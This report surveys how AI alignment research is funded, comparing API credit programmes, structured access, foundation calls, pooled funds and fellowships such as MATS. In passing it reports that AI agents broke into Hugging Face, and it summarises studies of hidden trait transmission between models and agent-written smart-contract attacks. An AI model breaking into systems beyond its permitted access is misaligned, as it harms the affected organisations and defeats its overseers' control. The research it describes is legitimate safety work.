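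Anthropic recommends one application and one account for a research programme with many members. A programme with 50 researchers would have $20 for each, unless the company approves a larger sum.

Waiting for the credits can cost more than they are worth. Suppose a researcher applies to OpenAI on 1 April, just after the March review, and hears in mid-June that she has succeeded. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* gives four to six weeks for the credits to arrive, so she receives them in the second half of July, more than three months after applying. If a month of supervised research costs $10,000, she shouldn't delay her work to wait for $1,000 in credits. Anthropic reviews applications monthly, which is faster, and suggests that applicants buy credits if they can't wait, though this is harder for those who applied because they had no money.

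Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month. It doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants or explain its decisions. If one application in 20 succeeded, applying would be worth $50 on average, which would justify spending an hour on the form but not a week.

OpenAI lists different subjects of interest on its grants site and its main website. The grants site includes interpretability, including how models work mechanistically, and robustness. The main website omits both and adds economic impacts and the design of human-AI interaction. A researcher who studies models' internals might decide whether to apply based on which page she read, though API credits would be of limited use to her anyway.

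Anthropic also supports scientists in other fields. Its *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers 10,000 scientists a free start with Claude and describes grants of extra usage credits that fund months of work. Anthropic (2026) invited applications in July for API grants to study rare diseases. These offers are for people who use Claude as a tool, whereas alignment researchers often want to show where it fails.

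### Depending on the company under test

A researcher who accepts credits from Anthropic to look for faults in Claude depends on Anthropic in several ways. The company decides whether her subject is a high priority, and it learns her plans before she has results. It can act against her account if her prompts break its usage policy too often, and she may need its help again for her next paper.

The companies have these rules partly because researchers testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack send much the same prompts as somebody planning one. A company that exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher would soon receive false claims. Anthropic says it couldn't sustain a free programme of this size if it also offered unreleased models or exemptions from the usage policy. It has to ration the credits, and giving them to research on the risks that worry it most is a reasonable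 way to do so.

The objection is that a company's priorities may leave out the faults that would embarrass it most. It might sincerely favour research on deception in future systems over research on whether its current chatbot harms lonely users. This can distort the field even if nobody suppresses a result, because researchers who want credits will learn to propose studies of the subjects the company funds most.

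The $1,000 probably creates little dependence, since it is a tenth of the cost of a month of supervised research. Researchers depend far more on access to the model, which they need even if they pay for it themselves. If a company closes a researcher's account, a cash grant from a foundation won't let her finish the study. She can switch to a competitor's model, but her new results won't be about the one she set out to test.

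### How influence on research might show

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) drew on published safety papers and interviews with AI researchers, and found that access to models considerably influenced which research agendas researchers chose. Researchers had dropped some projects on behaviour that only the most capable systems show, because they couldn't get sufficient access to a suitable model. Some of those who went ahead couldn't explain their results, because they didn't know how the company had built or trained the model.

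Influence on findings is harder to establish. Sharma and colleagues thanked OpenAI for access and still reported that its assistants flattered users. However, most of them worked at Anthropic, so they had less to fear from annoying OpenAI than an independent researcher would. They also reported faults in Anthropic's own product, Claude. One paper can show that a company's support doesn't always prevent criticism, but it can't show how often that support discourages criticism.

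Comparing papers by researchers who received credits with papers by those who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups probably chose different subjects. A company could run a fairer test by randomly assigning half of the qualified applicants to receive $1,000 in credits and the other half $1,000 in cash from a foundation. Independent readers would then count the papers in each group that reported a serious fault in the company's models. Suppose 50 per cent of the cash-funded papers did so, compared with 40 per cent of the credit-funded ones. With 50 papers in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each, it would be about 3.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

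If Anthropic and OpenAI offer researchers API credits and a competitor doesn't, researchers will probably find more faults in Claude and GPT than in the competitor's model. A reader who counted the published faults could wrongly conclude that the competitor's model was safer.

### Structured access

Bucknall and Trager propose giving researchers more access than ordinary customers while keeping the model on the company's machines. This is a form of structured access, in which technical controls and rules limit what each user can do. They divide access into five kinds:

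- sampling, which means sending prompts and receiving responses, and can include the probability of each possible token;
- fine-tuning the model;
- inspecting its parameters, activations or gradients;
- modifying those internals;
- information about the model, such as its training data, and access to related versions of it.

Even a small addition to ordinary sampling, such as an API that also returns the probability of each answer, can save money. Suppose the chatbot study uses multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter. One call to such an API would give the exact probability that the model picks the right letter on a given question, while even 20 samples would give only a rough estimate. This wouldn't work if the model reasoned at length first, because its final answer would depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

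Different research topics need different kinds of access. Bucknall and Trager found that many evaluations needed only sampling, preferably from a model the researcher had fine-tuned, while interpretability often required inspecting and modifying a model's internals. They recommended that companies build research APIs that offer token probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, more information about each model and continued access to old versions. Companies would limit at least some of this access to trusted researchers working on relevant projects.

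The two credit programmes only reduce the price of ordinary access. Outside these programmes, the companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning through its API, and Anthropic reopens some retired models. Anthropic lets only a very limited number of partners test its models before release.

A full research API would let outside researchers do experiments on closed models that they can now do only on open-weight ones. It could also make these researchers more dependent on the companies. Someone would have to decide who counted as a trusted researcher, and if a company decided, it could cut off a critic's access, which would be a much greater loss than $1,000 of credits. Companies would also need strong security, since anyone who could inspect all of a model's parameters could copy it.

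### Legal safe harbour

Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith safety research, even if their prompts broke the usage policy. In return, researchers would have duties such as protecting users' data and reporting dangerous flaws to the company before publishing them. The promise could cover researchers who pay for access as well as those with free credits.

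Neither credit programme includes one. OpenAI tells researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. An appeal may restore the account, but the researcher may have missed a conference deadline by then. She also can't know in advance whether her study will get her suspended.

Anthropic offers two partial alternatives. Researchers who look for ways around a model's safety training can apply to its bug bounty programme, which rewards such findings. Those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption from the usage policy. Requiring an employee's request is a sensible precaution against misuse, because the employee can vouch for the researcher's intentions. But it excludes researchers without a close contact at the company, who might be the most willing to embarrass it.

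Instead, an outside body, such as a university ethics board or a government institute, could vouch for researchers the company doesn't know. It would review a planned study and certify that the researcher was genuine, and the company would agree to leave her account open while she kept to the plan. The company would have to trust the reviewer. The company would also need a way to stop a study that turned out to be dangerous, and that power could again be abused.

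### Letting a third party choose

Companies can also supply credits without choosing who receives them. For the first round of its AI Safety Science programme, Schmidt Sciences selected 27 projects and offered them GPU time on the Center for AI Safety's cluster and access to OpenAI's API. Researchers in the programme could therefore retrain open-weight models and test closed ones without applying to OpenAI themselves. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered credits from frontier model providers in general.

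*CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, from the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, describes two of these projects. Kang planned to measure how well AI agents could carry out complex cyberattacks. A poor safety result could embarrass the company that supplied the model. Li planned to study how much access evaluators need for different kinds of tests, which bears directly on the case for structured access. The researchers didn't have to persuade OpenAI that their subjects deserved support, though it might have funded both projects itself.

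An intermediary removes only part of researchers' dependence on the company, which still sets the usage policy and can stop donating. Researchers may also have other ties to the company. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* reports that Zico Kolter, who helped break through GPT-4's safety training in 2023, had joined OpenAI's board by the time Schmidt Sciences selected him. A board seat is a much closer tie than a few thousand dollars of credits, and no rule about who allocates credits would address it. The university did disclose the tie, and Kolter's earlier work hardly suggests that he is reluctant to criticise OpenAI.

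An intermediary can also close. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors paid for the AI Safety Fund, which makes research grants. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies had founded, then took over the fund, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Researchers who applied for the remaining money were again asking an organisation set up by the developers whose models they might want to test.

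## Pooled funds and large foundation grants

The AI Safety Fund is a pooled fund, in which several funders put money into one selection process. Pooled funds and large foundations often choose projects through an open call for proposals. Applicants can ask for far more than they could from a regrantor, but a call usually takes months, while a regrantor's money can arrive within a week. Applicants also have to estimate at the start how much compute they will need.

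### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

The UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The project's partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Schmidt Sciences. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of AWS cloud credits, and private investment for companies working on alignment.

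The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* divides the application into two stages. In the first, applicants had up to 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for what they would produce and when, and 200 for the budget. The institute judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans and budgets with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the revised proposals, which makes sense because a sponsor who has spent four weeks on a proposal may want it to win.

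The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the funded projects are in only eight countries. Decisions were due eight to ten weeks after the September deadline. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, though the winners may have heard earlier.

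This process takes a lot of researchers' time. Suppose a first-stage application takes two days and a full one takes another ten. Together, 800 applicants and 101 finalists would spend about 2,600 days, or 43 days for each project funded. At $10,000 a month for a researcher, that is roughly $20,000 per grant. New partners had raised the fund to £27 million by the time of the awards, an average of £450,000 per project, so the applicants' time would cost less than 4 per cent of that. The same process would not make sense for Manifund's grants for named experiments, which averaged $9,800 per project, about half the estimated cost of the applicants' time.

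### How compute enters the budget

The Alignment Project offers cloud credits separately from cash. The institute puts together a different package for each project, but an equal split of the £5 million in AWS credits would give each about £83,000. At Runpod's higher price, that would buy some 25,000 hours on an H100, compared with the 120 hours that the study of insecure code needs. The credits might buy fewer hours from Amazon, whose prices may be higher than Runpod's.

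Credits also spare researchers from having to pay for compute up front. The institute pays cash monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their progress, so a team that rents £20,000 of GPU time in March has to pay the bill before it gets the money back. A university can manage this easily, but a three-person nonprofit might not be able to. The institute considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases.

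Someone working alone may not be able to apply. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* invites applications from independent teams anywhere in the world, but the longer guidance requires applicants to name a university, a registered nonprofit or a company. An independent researcher would probably need one of these to host the project.

Many of the funded projects are in fields that need little compute, such as mathematics and economics. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. They may benefit more from discussing ideas with an alignment researcher, which the institute also offers, than from cloud credits. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford do need GPUs. They are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and want to know whether it still works on models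 of a meaningful size.

There are no results from a second round. In February the AI Security Institute said that applications would open in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. An earlier one, the Challenge Fund, offered £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and nonprofits, with compute considered case by case, according to the institute's *Grants*. A researcher who had postponed an expensive experiment until the summer round would have had to seek funding elsewhere.

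### What OpenAI's £5.6 million can influence

OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the £27 million. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit partner of the fund, helps administer the grant. OpenAI says its money let the fund support more projects that experts had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. At the average grant size, the contribution would pay for about 12 projects.

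If the panel had ranked the proposals before OpenAI joined, the company could only affect how far down the list the money went. A researcher whose work might embarrass OpenAI would be safer applying to this fund than to the company's own credit programme, where OpenAI chooses the recipients.

But OpenAI's statement is a promise only about its own conduct. The AI Security Institute's 2025 rules let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, and other companies in the coalition may have done so even if OpenAI chose not to. The institute could clarify this by publishing which funders scored applications and whether their scores changed any decisions.

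Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, was also on the Alignment Project's advisory board when it launched, months before OpenAI announced its gift. He is a leading expert on attacks against AI models, and advisers don't necessarily choose grants. Still, an applicant planning to test OpenAI's models would want to know whether he helped decide on their application.

OpenAI also has influence through its choice of fund. It argues that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders should test different assumptions and explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This division reflects who has the resources, but it also leaves OpenAI to run many of the experiments most likely to find faults in its own products. The Alignment Project had set its priorities before OpenAI joined, so OpenAI wasn't responsible for the fund's focus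 on theory. But it could choose a fund whose subjects suited it over one that paid outsiders to test ChatGPT.

The fund might also avoid offending OpenAI in the hope of another gift. Having many funders reduces this risk. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) argues that diverse funding helps the research nonprofit stay independent. The announcement names five principal supporters but not the amount each gave. If one had provided $25 million of the $30 million, losing it would be nearly as bad as losing a sole funder. The Alignment Project would still have about £21 million without OpenAI, so the institute could risk disappointing the company.

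### Two foundation calls

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 call for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* has a separate type of grant, "research expenses", for API fees, cloud compute and data from human participants. Open Philanthropy promised faster decisions on some of these grants. A researcher who already had a salary could therefore apply for only the cost of her experiments. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Small grants then needed little more than a fuller plan and a short video call.

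The usual minimum of $50,000 was still high for a single API study, enough to run the full chatbot study on Claude Opus 5.5 almost 18 times. A grant that size suited people with a series of experiments, or with one that needed a large model. For example, Open Philanthropy wanted anyone proposing a more transparent kind of language model to build at least the equivalent of Pythia. Reproducing the billion-parameter version of Pythia costs about $3,600 in GPU time, but developing a new design would mean training many versions that didn't work.

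Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call, Science of Trustworthy AI, offered grants for projects lasting one to three years, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more. It was most interested in ambitious proposals for the higher tier and preferred collaborations between several laboratories. Schmidt Sciences limits overheads to 10 per cent. Its awards can be much smaller than the maximum. Ohio State University researchers have received $500,000 and $92,364 from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety work, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026).

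| | Manifund regrant | Alignment Project, first round | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Half were about $6,000 or less | £50,000 to £1 million | $50,000 to $5 million | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more |
| Planned speed | Money can arrive within a week of the recommendation | Decision 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline | Decision about two months after the full proposal | Decision in the summer after a May deadline |
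| Who reviews | One regrantor, with a possible veto by Manifund | Independent panel, and funders if they wish | Foundation staff | Staff and outside reviewers |
| Compute | Usually part of the cash grant | Cloud credits in addition to cash | Separate type of grant, or part of a project budget | Cash or time on the foundation's machines, plus API credits |

A funder's list of topics can steer research even when its reviewers are fair. Open Philanthropy named 21 research areas, starred its favourites and warned that it would have a high bar for three others. It admitted that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew. Researchers could still apply with ideas outside the list, but they might do better with a regrantor who understood their idea.

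### Coefficient Giving's larger grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts it on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, or more than $11 million a day. By comparison, about $7 million went through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026.

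The foundation now encourages its strongest grantees to consider how they could use more money, including for larger compute budgets and higher salaries. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

A foundation can now approve a large grant quickly. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so the foundation had less need to investigate his ability. A grant to an unknown researcher would probably take longer.

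Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, more than four times the total for the Alignment Project's 60 projects. Geoffrey Irving, who was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project launched, leads the new organisation. The foundation confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much compute it needs. Resolution will regrant a small part of the base to alignment research elsewhere and to shared infrastructure.

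The conditions are sensible because Resolution could easily have more compute than its staff can use. It wants AI agents to do part of its research, and had nearly 30 staff in its first few months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. If 30 staff did nothing but check the agents' work, and each month of checking covered four months of agent work, as assumed earlier, the work they could check in a year would cost about $920,000 at $4 an hour. Resolution could spend far more on harder problems, where agents need longer to reason, or on GPU experiments. But buying tens of millions of dollars' worth of routine agent work would achieve little until it hired more people or found a reliable way to automate the checking.

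### One large organisation or many small ones

Resolution argues that alignment research at universities and small nonprofits is too slow to keep up with companies that have more resources and get results back faster. It calls for a critical mass of researchers in related areas, working closely together, with plenty of tokens and GPUs.

Some experiments need large grants. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. If Coefficient Giving had divided its $160 million into 16,000 grants of $10,000, no recipient could have paid for those runs alone. But a grant of $500,000 would be enough, and both the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences give grants of that size. Resolution plans low- and medium-scale GPU experiments and no large training runs. The cost of individual experiments therefore doesn't explain why one organisation needs $160 million. The case for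 such a large grant depends more on whether researchers achieve much more when they work in one well-funded team.

A large team can hire engineers to maintain its machines and keep its GPUs in use when individual projects pause. It can also start urgent work without applying for a new grant. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate. A researcher waiting for a grant call to open might have missed the chance to help, though even Redwood needed OpenAI's cooperation.

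Large grants also save the funder's time. Coefficient Giving says limited staff time is the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact. Making 16,000 small grants would occupy eight people for a year if each application took an hour to review, even if none were rejected. A well-funded foundation may therefore turn down a good $10,000 project because nobody has time to read about it.

The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* takes the opposite approach. The institute warns that AI development may concentrate compute, talent and decisions in too few places, and it offers grants, offices and compute through hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The warning is about AI as a whole, not Coefficient Giving's grants, but it also applies to alignment research. If one organisation chooses a poor method, everyone there may spend years on it. Several independent groups are more likely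 to try different methods, provided they don't all take advice from the same few experts. The institute gives priority to people who want to work in person at its hubs, so its compute isn't equally available to everyone either.

Whether large grants leave less money for small groups depends partly on how funders would otherwise have spent it. Coefficient Giving's commitments are on track to rise by about $650 million in 2026, four times the Resolution grant, so it could have funded Resolution without cutting anyone else's budget. Its totals don't show how much went to small groups. Two sources of medium-sized grants closed, since Open Philanthropy's technical call ended in 2025 and the Alignment Project's promised second round didn't open. Others appeared, including the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call in which Schmidt Sciences took part. It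 invited applications in 2026 for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million.

Small groups may lose people to Resolution even if they don't lose money. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer. It has also merged with Timaeus, which four Manifund regrantors helped to start. Timaeus's researchers may get more done with Resolution's compute, but junior researchers have one fewer independent group to join. The field could lose a lot if experienced supervisors leave universities and take on fewer students, but it gains if they supervise more people at Resolution than they did before.

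Resolution's regranting budget could help outsiders whose projects are too small for Coefficient Giving. Its staff would understand the technical proposals and could pay for an experiment that checked their own results. However, applicants might hesitate to criticise Resolution's methods, and Resolution might prefer projects that support its agenda. Coefficient Giving could reduce these problems by also funding regrantors unconnected to Resolution.

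### Foundations that depend on AI wealth

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and its own money may depend on the success of AI companies. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That figure covers all causes, and only part of it would go to AI safety. Much of the money could come from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's February valuation of $380 billion, the pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

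Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Even a foundation that stops donors from choosing individual projects can't protect researchers from a fall in the donors' wealth. In late November, after Anthropic had gone public, Austin Chen asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on Claude's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's largest donor, is also heavily exposed to AI.

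Another commenter suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. This is plausible for research on future superintelligence, but researchers would still need money to study the models already in use. A group that relies on one $10,000 grant at a time would probably run out of money long before Resolution did.

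## Mentored research programmes

A foundation without time to review thousands of $10,000 proposals can instead make one large grant to a mentored programme, which then chooses the researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, tried this early. Its grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $316,000 for MATS in June 2022. The fund averaged 69 applications a month that year, and the grant spared its staff from assessing every MATS scholar separately.

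### Why compute comes with a supervisor

Without a mentor, the researcher who fine-tunes models on insecure code might start with a 70-billion-parameter model and spend most of his money before noticing that his test questions are ambiguous. A mentor who has run similar studies would tell him to test the questions first on an 8-billion-parameter model, at about a tenth of the cost. She would also have a rough idea of which research questions someone can answer in three months.

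Mentors can also save money by recognising failure early. Suppose each idea has a 20 per cent chance of working and a researcher working alone takes four weeks to recognise a bad one. In 12 weeks he can try three ideas, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If weekly meetings help him drop bad ideas after two weeks, he can try six, and the chance rises to 74 per cent. If the mentor also steers him towards ideas with a 30 per cent chance of working, it reaches 88 per cent. He spends no more on compute if each abandoned idea uses half as much as before.

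The drawback is that some good ideas need more than two weeks to show promise. One MATS mentor thought most projects at a recent poster session were shallow, and blamed the pressure on fellows to produce work that helps their careers.

A mentor can also vouch for the spending. A funder who can't tell whether a beginner needs $12,000 of GPU time can ask the mentor, who sees the beginner's results every week. Leopold Aschenbrenner relied on Ethan Perez in a similar way in 2023.

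### How MATS chooses and supports fellows

MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Each cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's selection data. The summer 2026 cohort drew 2,203 applicants. A language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest, which left 804 for the mentors to review. The mentors ranked 189, and 126 received offers, which is 5.7 per cent of applicants. In summer 2022, MATS accepted about a third of applicants.

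Fellows usually work on their own project, which they plan with their mentor in the early weeks. Mentors differ in how often they meet fellows and how closely they direct them. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, scholars in winter 2024–25 spent one or two hours a week with their mentor. After about a month, each wrote a short plan explaining what danger the project addressed, how it would help and what it would produce.

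MATS also employs research managers, who check on progress and help with stalled projects. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort estimated, at the median, that this help was worth $3,000 and let them accomplish 10 per cent more. The same gain across all 100 current mentors would be equivalent to adding ten mentors. These are the mentors' own estimates, but even a small gain is useful when supervisors are scarce.

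The compute budget has grown quickly. The totals in the last column are approximate and assume that a fellow spends the full monthly allowance.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Compute | Total compute per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total | $12,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | $18,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month | Up to $43,000 |
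| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | $60,000 |

MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel. Its summer compute budget for 120 fellows was about $1.4 million, roughly 17 times the earlier estimate for compute in the named experiments that Manifund's regrantors funded over 15 months. A junior researcher who needs GPU time may therefore do better applying for a fellowship than looking for a regrantor, though most MATS applicants get neither a mentor nor compute.

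About three-quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months after the initial weeks, though MATS put the share at over 80 per cent when it advertised the autumn cohort. Acceptance into the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. In 2024–25, scholars had to get funding for a four-month extension from the Long-Term Future Fund or another funder. MATS now funds the extension itself, so it decides who continues, a decision that a grantmaker used to make.

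### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship grew out of arrangements like the one Perez had in 2023. When Anthropic announced the pilot, it said its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. Its examples included the debate paper, the robot-pose paper and the forum post on reward hacking, all discussed earlier. The pilot was for 10 to 15 fellows over six months, starting in March 2025, and Anthropic aimed for each fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper.

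By the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic had shortened the programme to four months. *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* (Klein, 2026) gives the terms as $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute, which matches Anthropic's call for applications. Over four months, the compute funding comes to about $60,000, nearly as much as the stipend. At Runpod's higher price, that would buy about 13,700 H100 hours, more than enough to run four H100s continuously for the whole programme.

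Klein is less reliable on outcomes. He reports that more than 40 per cent of fellows joined Anthropic full-time, but Anthropic says only that this share received full-time offers, which some may have turned down. He also presents access to frontier-scale models as a special advantage of the programme. Anthropic says fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs, which anyone with the same budget could use.

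Anthropic didn't give an acceptance rate or a cohort size when it invited applications for 2026. Fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic can't sponsor their visas. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half its fellows are international.

OpenAI's safety researchers also take on outsiders through MATS. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a fellow describes joining the OpenAI safety team's stream for autumn 2026 after applying with no machine learning experience on their CV.

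### Small grants and hackathons

BlueDot Impact's rapid grants provide much less money and supervision than MATS. The 77 grants described earlier together cost less than the stipends and compute of two MATS fellows in summer 2026. Most went to participants and facilitators in BlueDot's own courses, and many of the projects came out of a short project course on technical AI safety. BlueDot therefore already knew something about many applicants, and its teaching provided some of the guidance a mentor would give.

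BlueDot looks for work already under way, a specific cost that is holding it up, and a reason to think the work matters. These criteria are an easy way to find people whose main constraint is compute. Someone who has written the code for an evaluation and needs $300 of credits to run it probably doesn't need 12 weeks in Berkeley, while $300 won't help much if the applicant doesn't know what to test. However, BlueDot thought some of its most valuable grants had nothing to do with compute, and it has since widened the programme to include events and community building.

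Apart Research, one of Manifund's grantees, starts with weekend hackathons. Small teams test an idea and submit a short report, and Apart helps some of the most promising teams develop their work into a paper. A weekend project might use only a few dollars of API credits, so Apart can see what a team does before anyone pays for a larger experiment. The format favours questions that produce some result in two days.

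### What fellows have produced

Some of the best-known recent alignment papers came from these programmes. One project Anthropic lists is *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, but the effect usually disappeared when the two models were of different types. Developers often train models on text from other models, and the result suggests that removing visibly bad text may not be enough to stop harmful tendencies from spreading.

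Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues studied theft from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They ran AI agents against simulated copies of contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, and the agents wrote attacks worth $4.6 million. The team then tested agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694, and running GPT-5 on all of these contracts cost $3,476. One month of an Anthropic fellow's compute allowance would cover that cost, while OpenAI's usual $1,000 of credits would cover less than a third of it.

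Other fellows at Anthropic built public tools for tracing a model's reasoning through its internals. The August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers also involved the fellowship.

MATS fellows have co-authored more than 160 papers, which together have over 7,800 citations, an average of nearly 50 per paper. That is about one paper for every three researchers MATS has supported, though several fellows may share a paper and the newest have had little time to publish. Forty of the papers have at least 40 citations. The figures don't show how much the fellows contributed to each paper, or how many citations their mentors would have attracted without them.

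According to MATS, about 80 per cent of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent have co-founded an organisation or research team. Alumni have started more than 30 organisations and teams, including Apollo Research and Timaeus.

Anthropic's percentages probably cover far fewer people. Its 2026 call for applications says over 80 per cent of fellows in "previous cohorts" produced papers, but the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a listing for students, attributes the figure to one earlier cohort. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's details, attributes the 40 per cent figure for job offers to the first cohort alone. If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, as few as five received offers.

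### Would they have succeeded anyway?

A programme that accepts one applicant in 17 should have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing, so their success is weak evidence that the programme made a difference.

In 2024 MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what difference it had made and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. Seventy-eight per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure does not separate the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a chance of 10 per cent.

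The low response rate also makes the share of alumni doing alignment research uncertain. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents, about 56 people, were doing it in a job or independently. Among all of the roughly 157 alumni, the share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. MATS's later figure of 80 per cent makes the low end unlikely, but it doesn't measure how many alumni would have entered the field anyway.

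Founders' accounts are more specific. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. Manifund's grant also helped Timaeus start sooner, so a donor who credited MATS and Manifund each with all of Timaeus's work would count that work twice.

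MATS says its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety quickly, so it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. It argues that anyone with a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation, would take that instead. This is a fair reply to the claim that fellows didn't need help at all, but it doesn't show how long they would have taken to find another route, which matters most when judging a programme meant to save time.

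Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would help show a programme's effect, but neither MATS nor Anthropic has published such a comparison. Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail but kept the results private. AI Safety Camp, a much cheaper programme, commissioned an outside assessment. Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* discloses that the directors of their consultancy had attended the camp. It warns that the camp's researchers might have entered the field without it, because the camp attracts people who are already interested.

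MATS has objected to choosing fellows at random. Its mentors are volunteers who want to pick the people they work with, and the results might take 6 to 18 months to appear. MATS also fears that even one weaker cohort would waste time the field doesn't have. It could still look back at the applicants it has already turned down.

The 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026 are the obvious group to follow. Each had been ranked by at least one mentor, so they should resemble the weakest of the 126 who received offers. In early 2028, MATS could check how many from each group work in AI safety and how many have published, mostly from public information. If about half of each group had published, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 8 percentage points, so only a gap of 15 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Combining several cohorts would make it possible to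 detect smaller effects.

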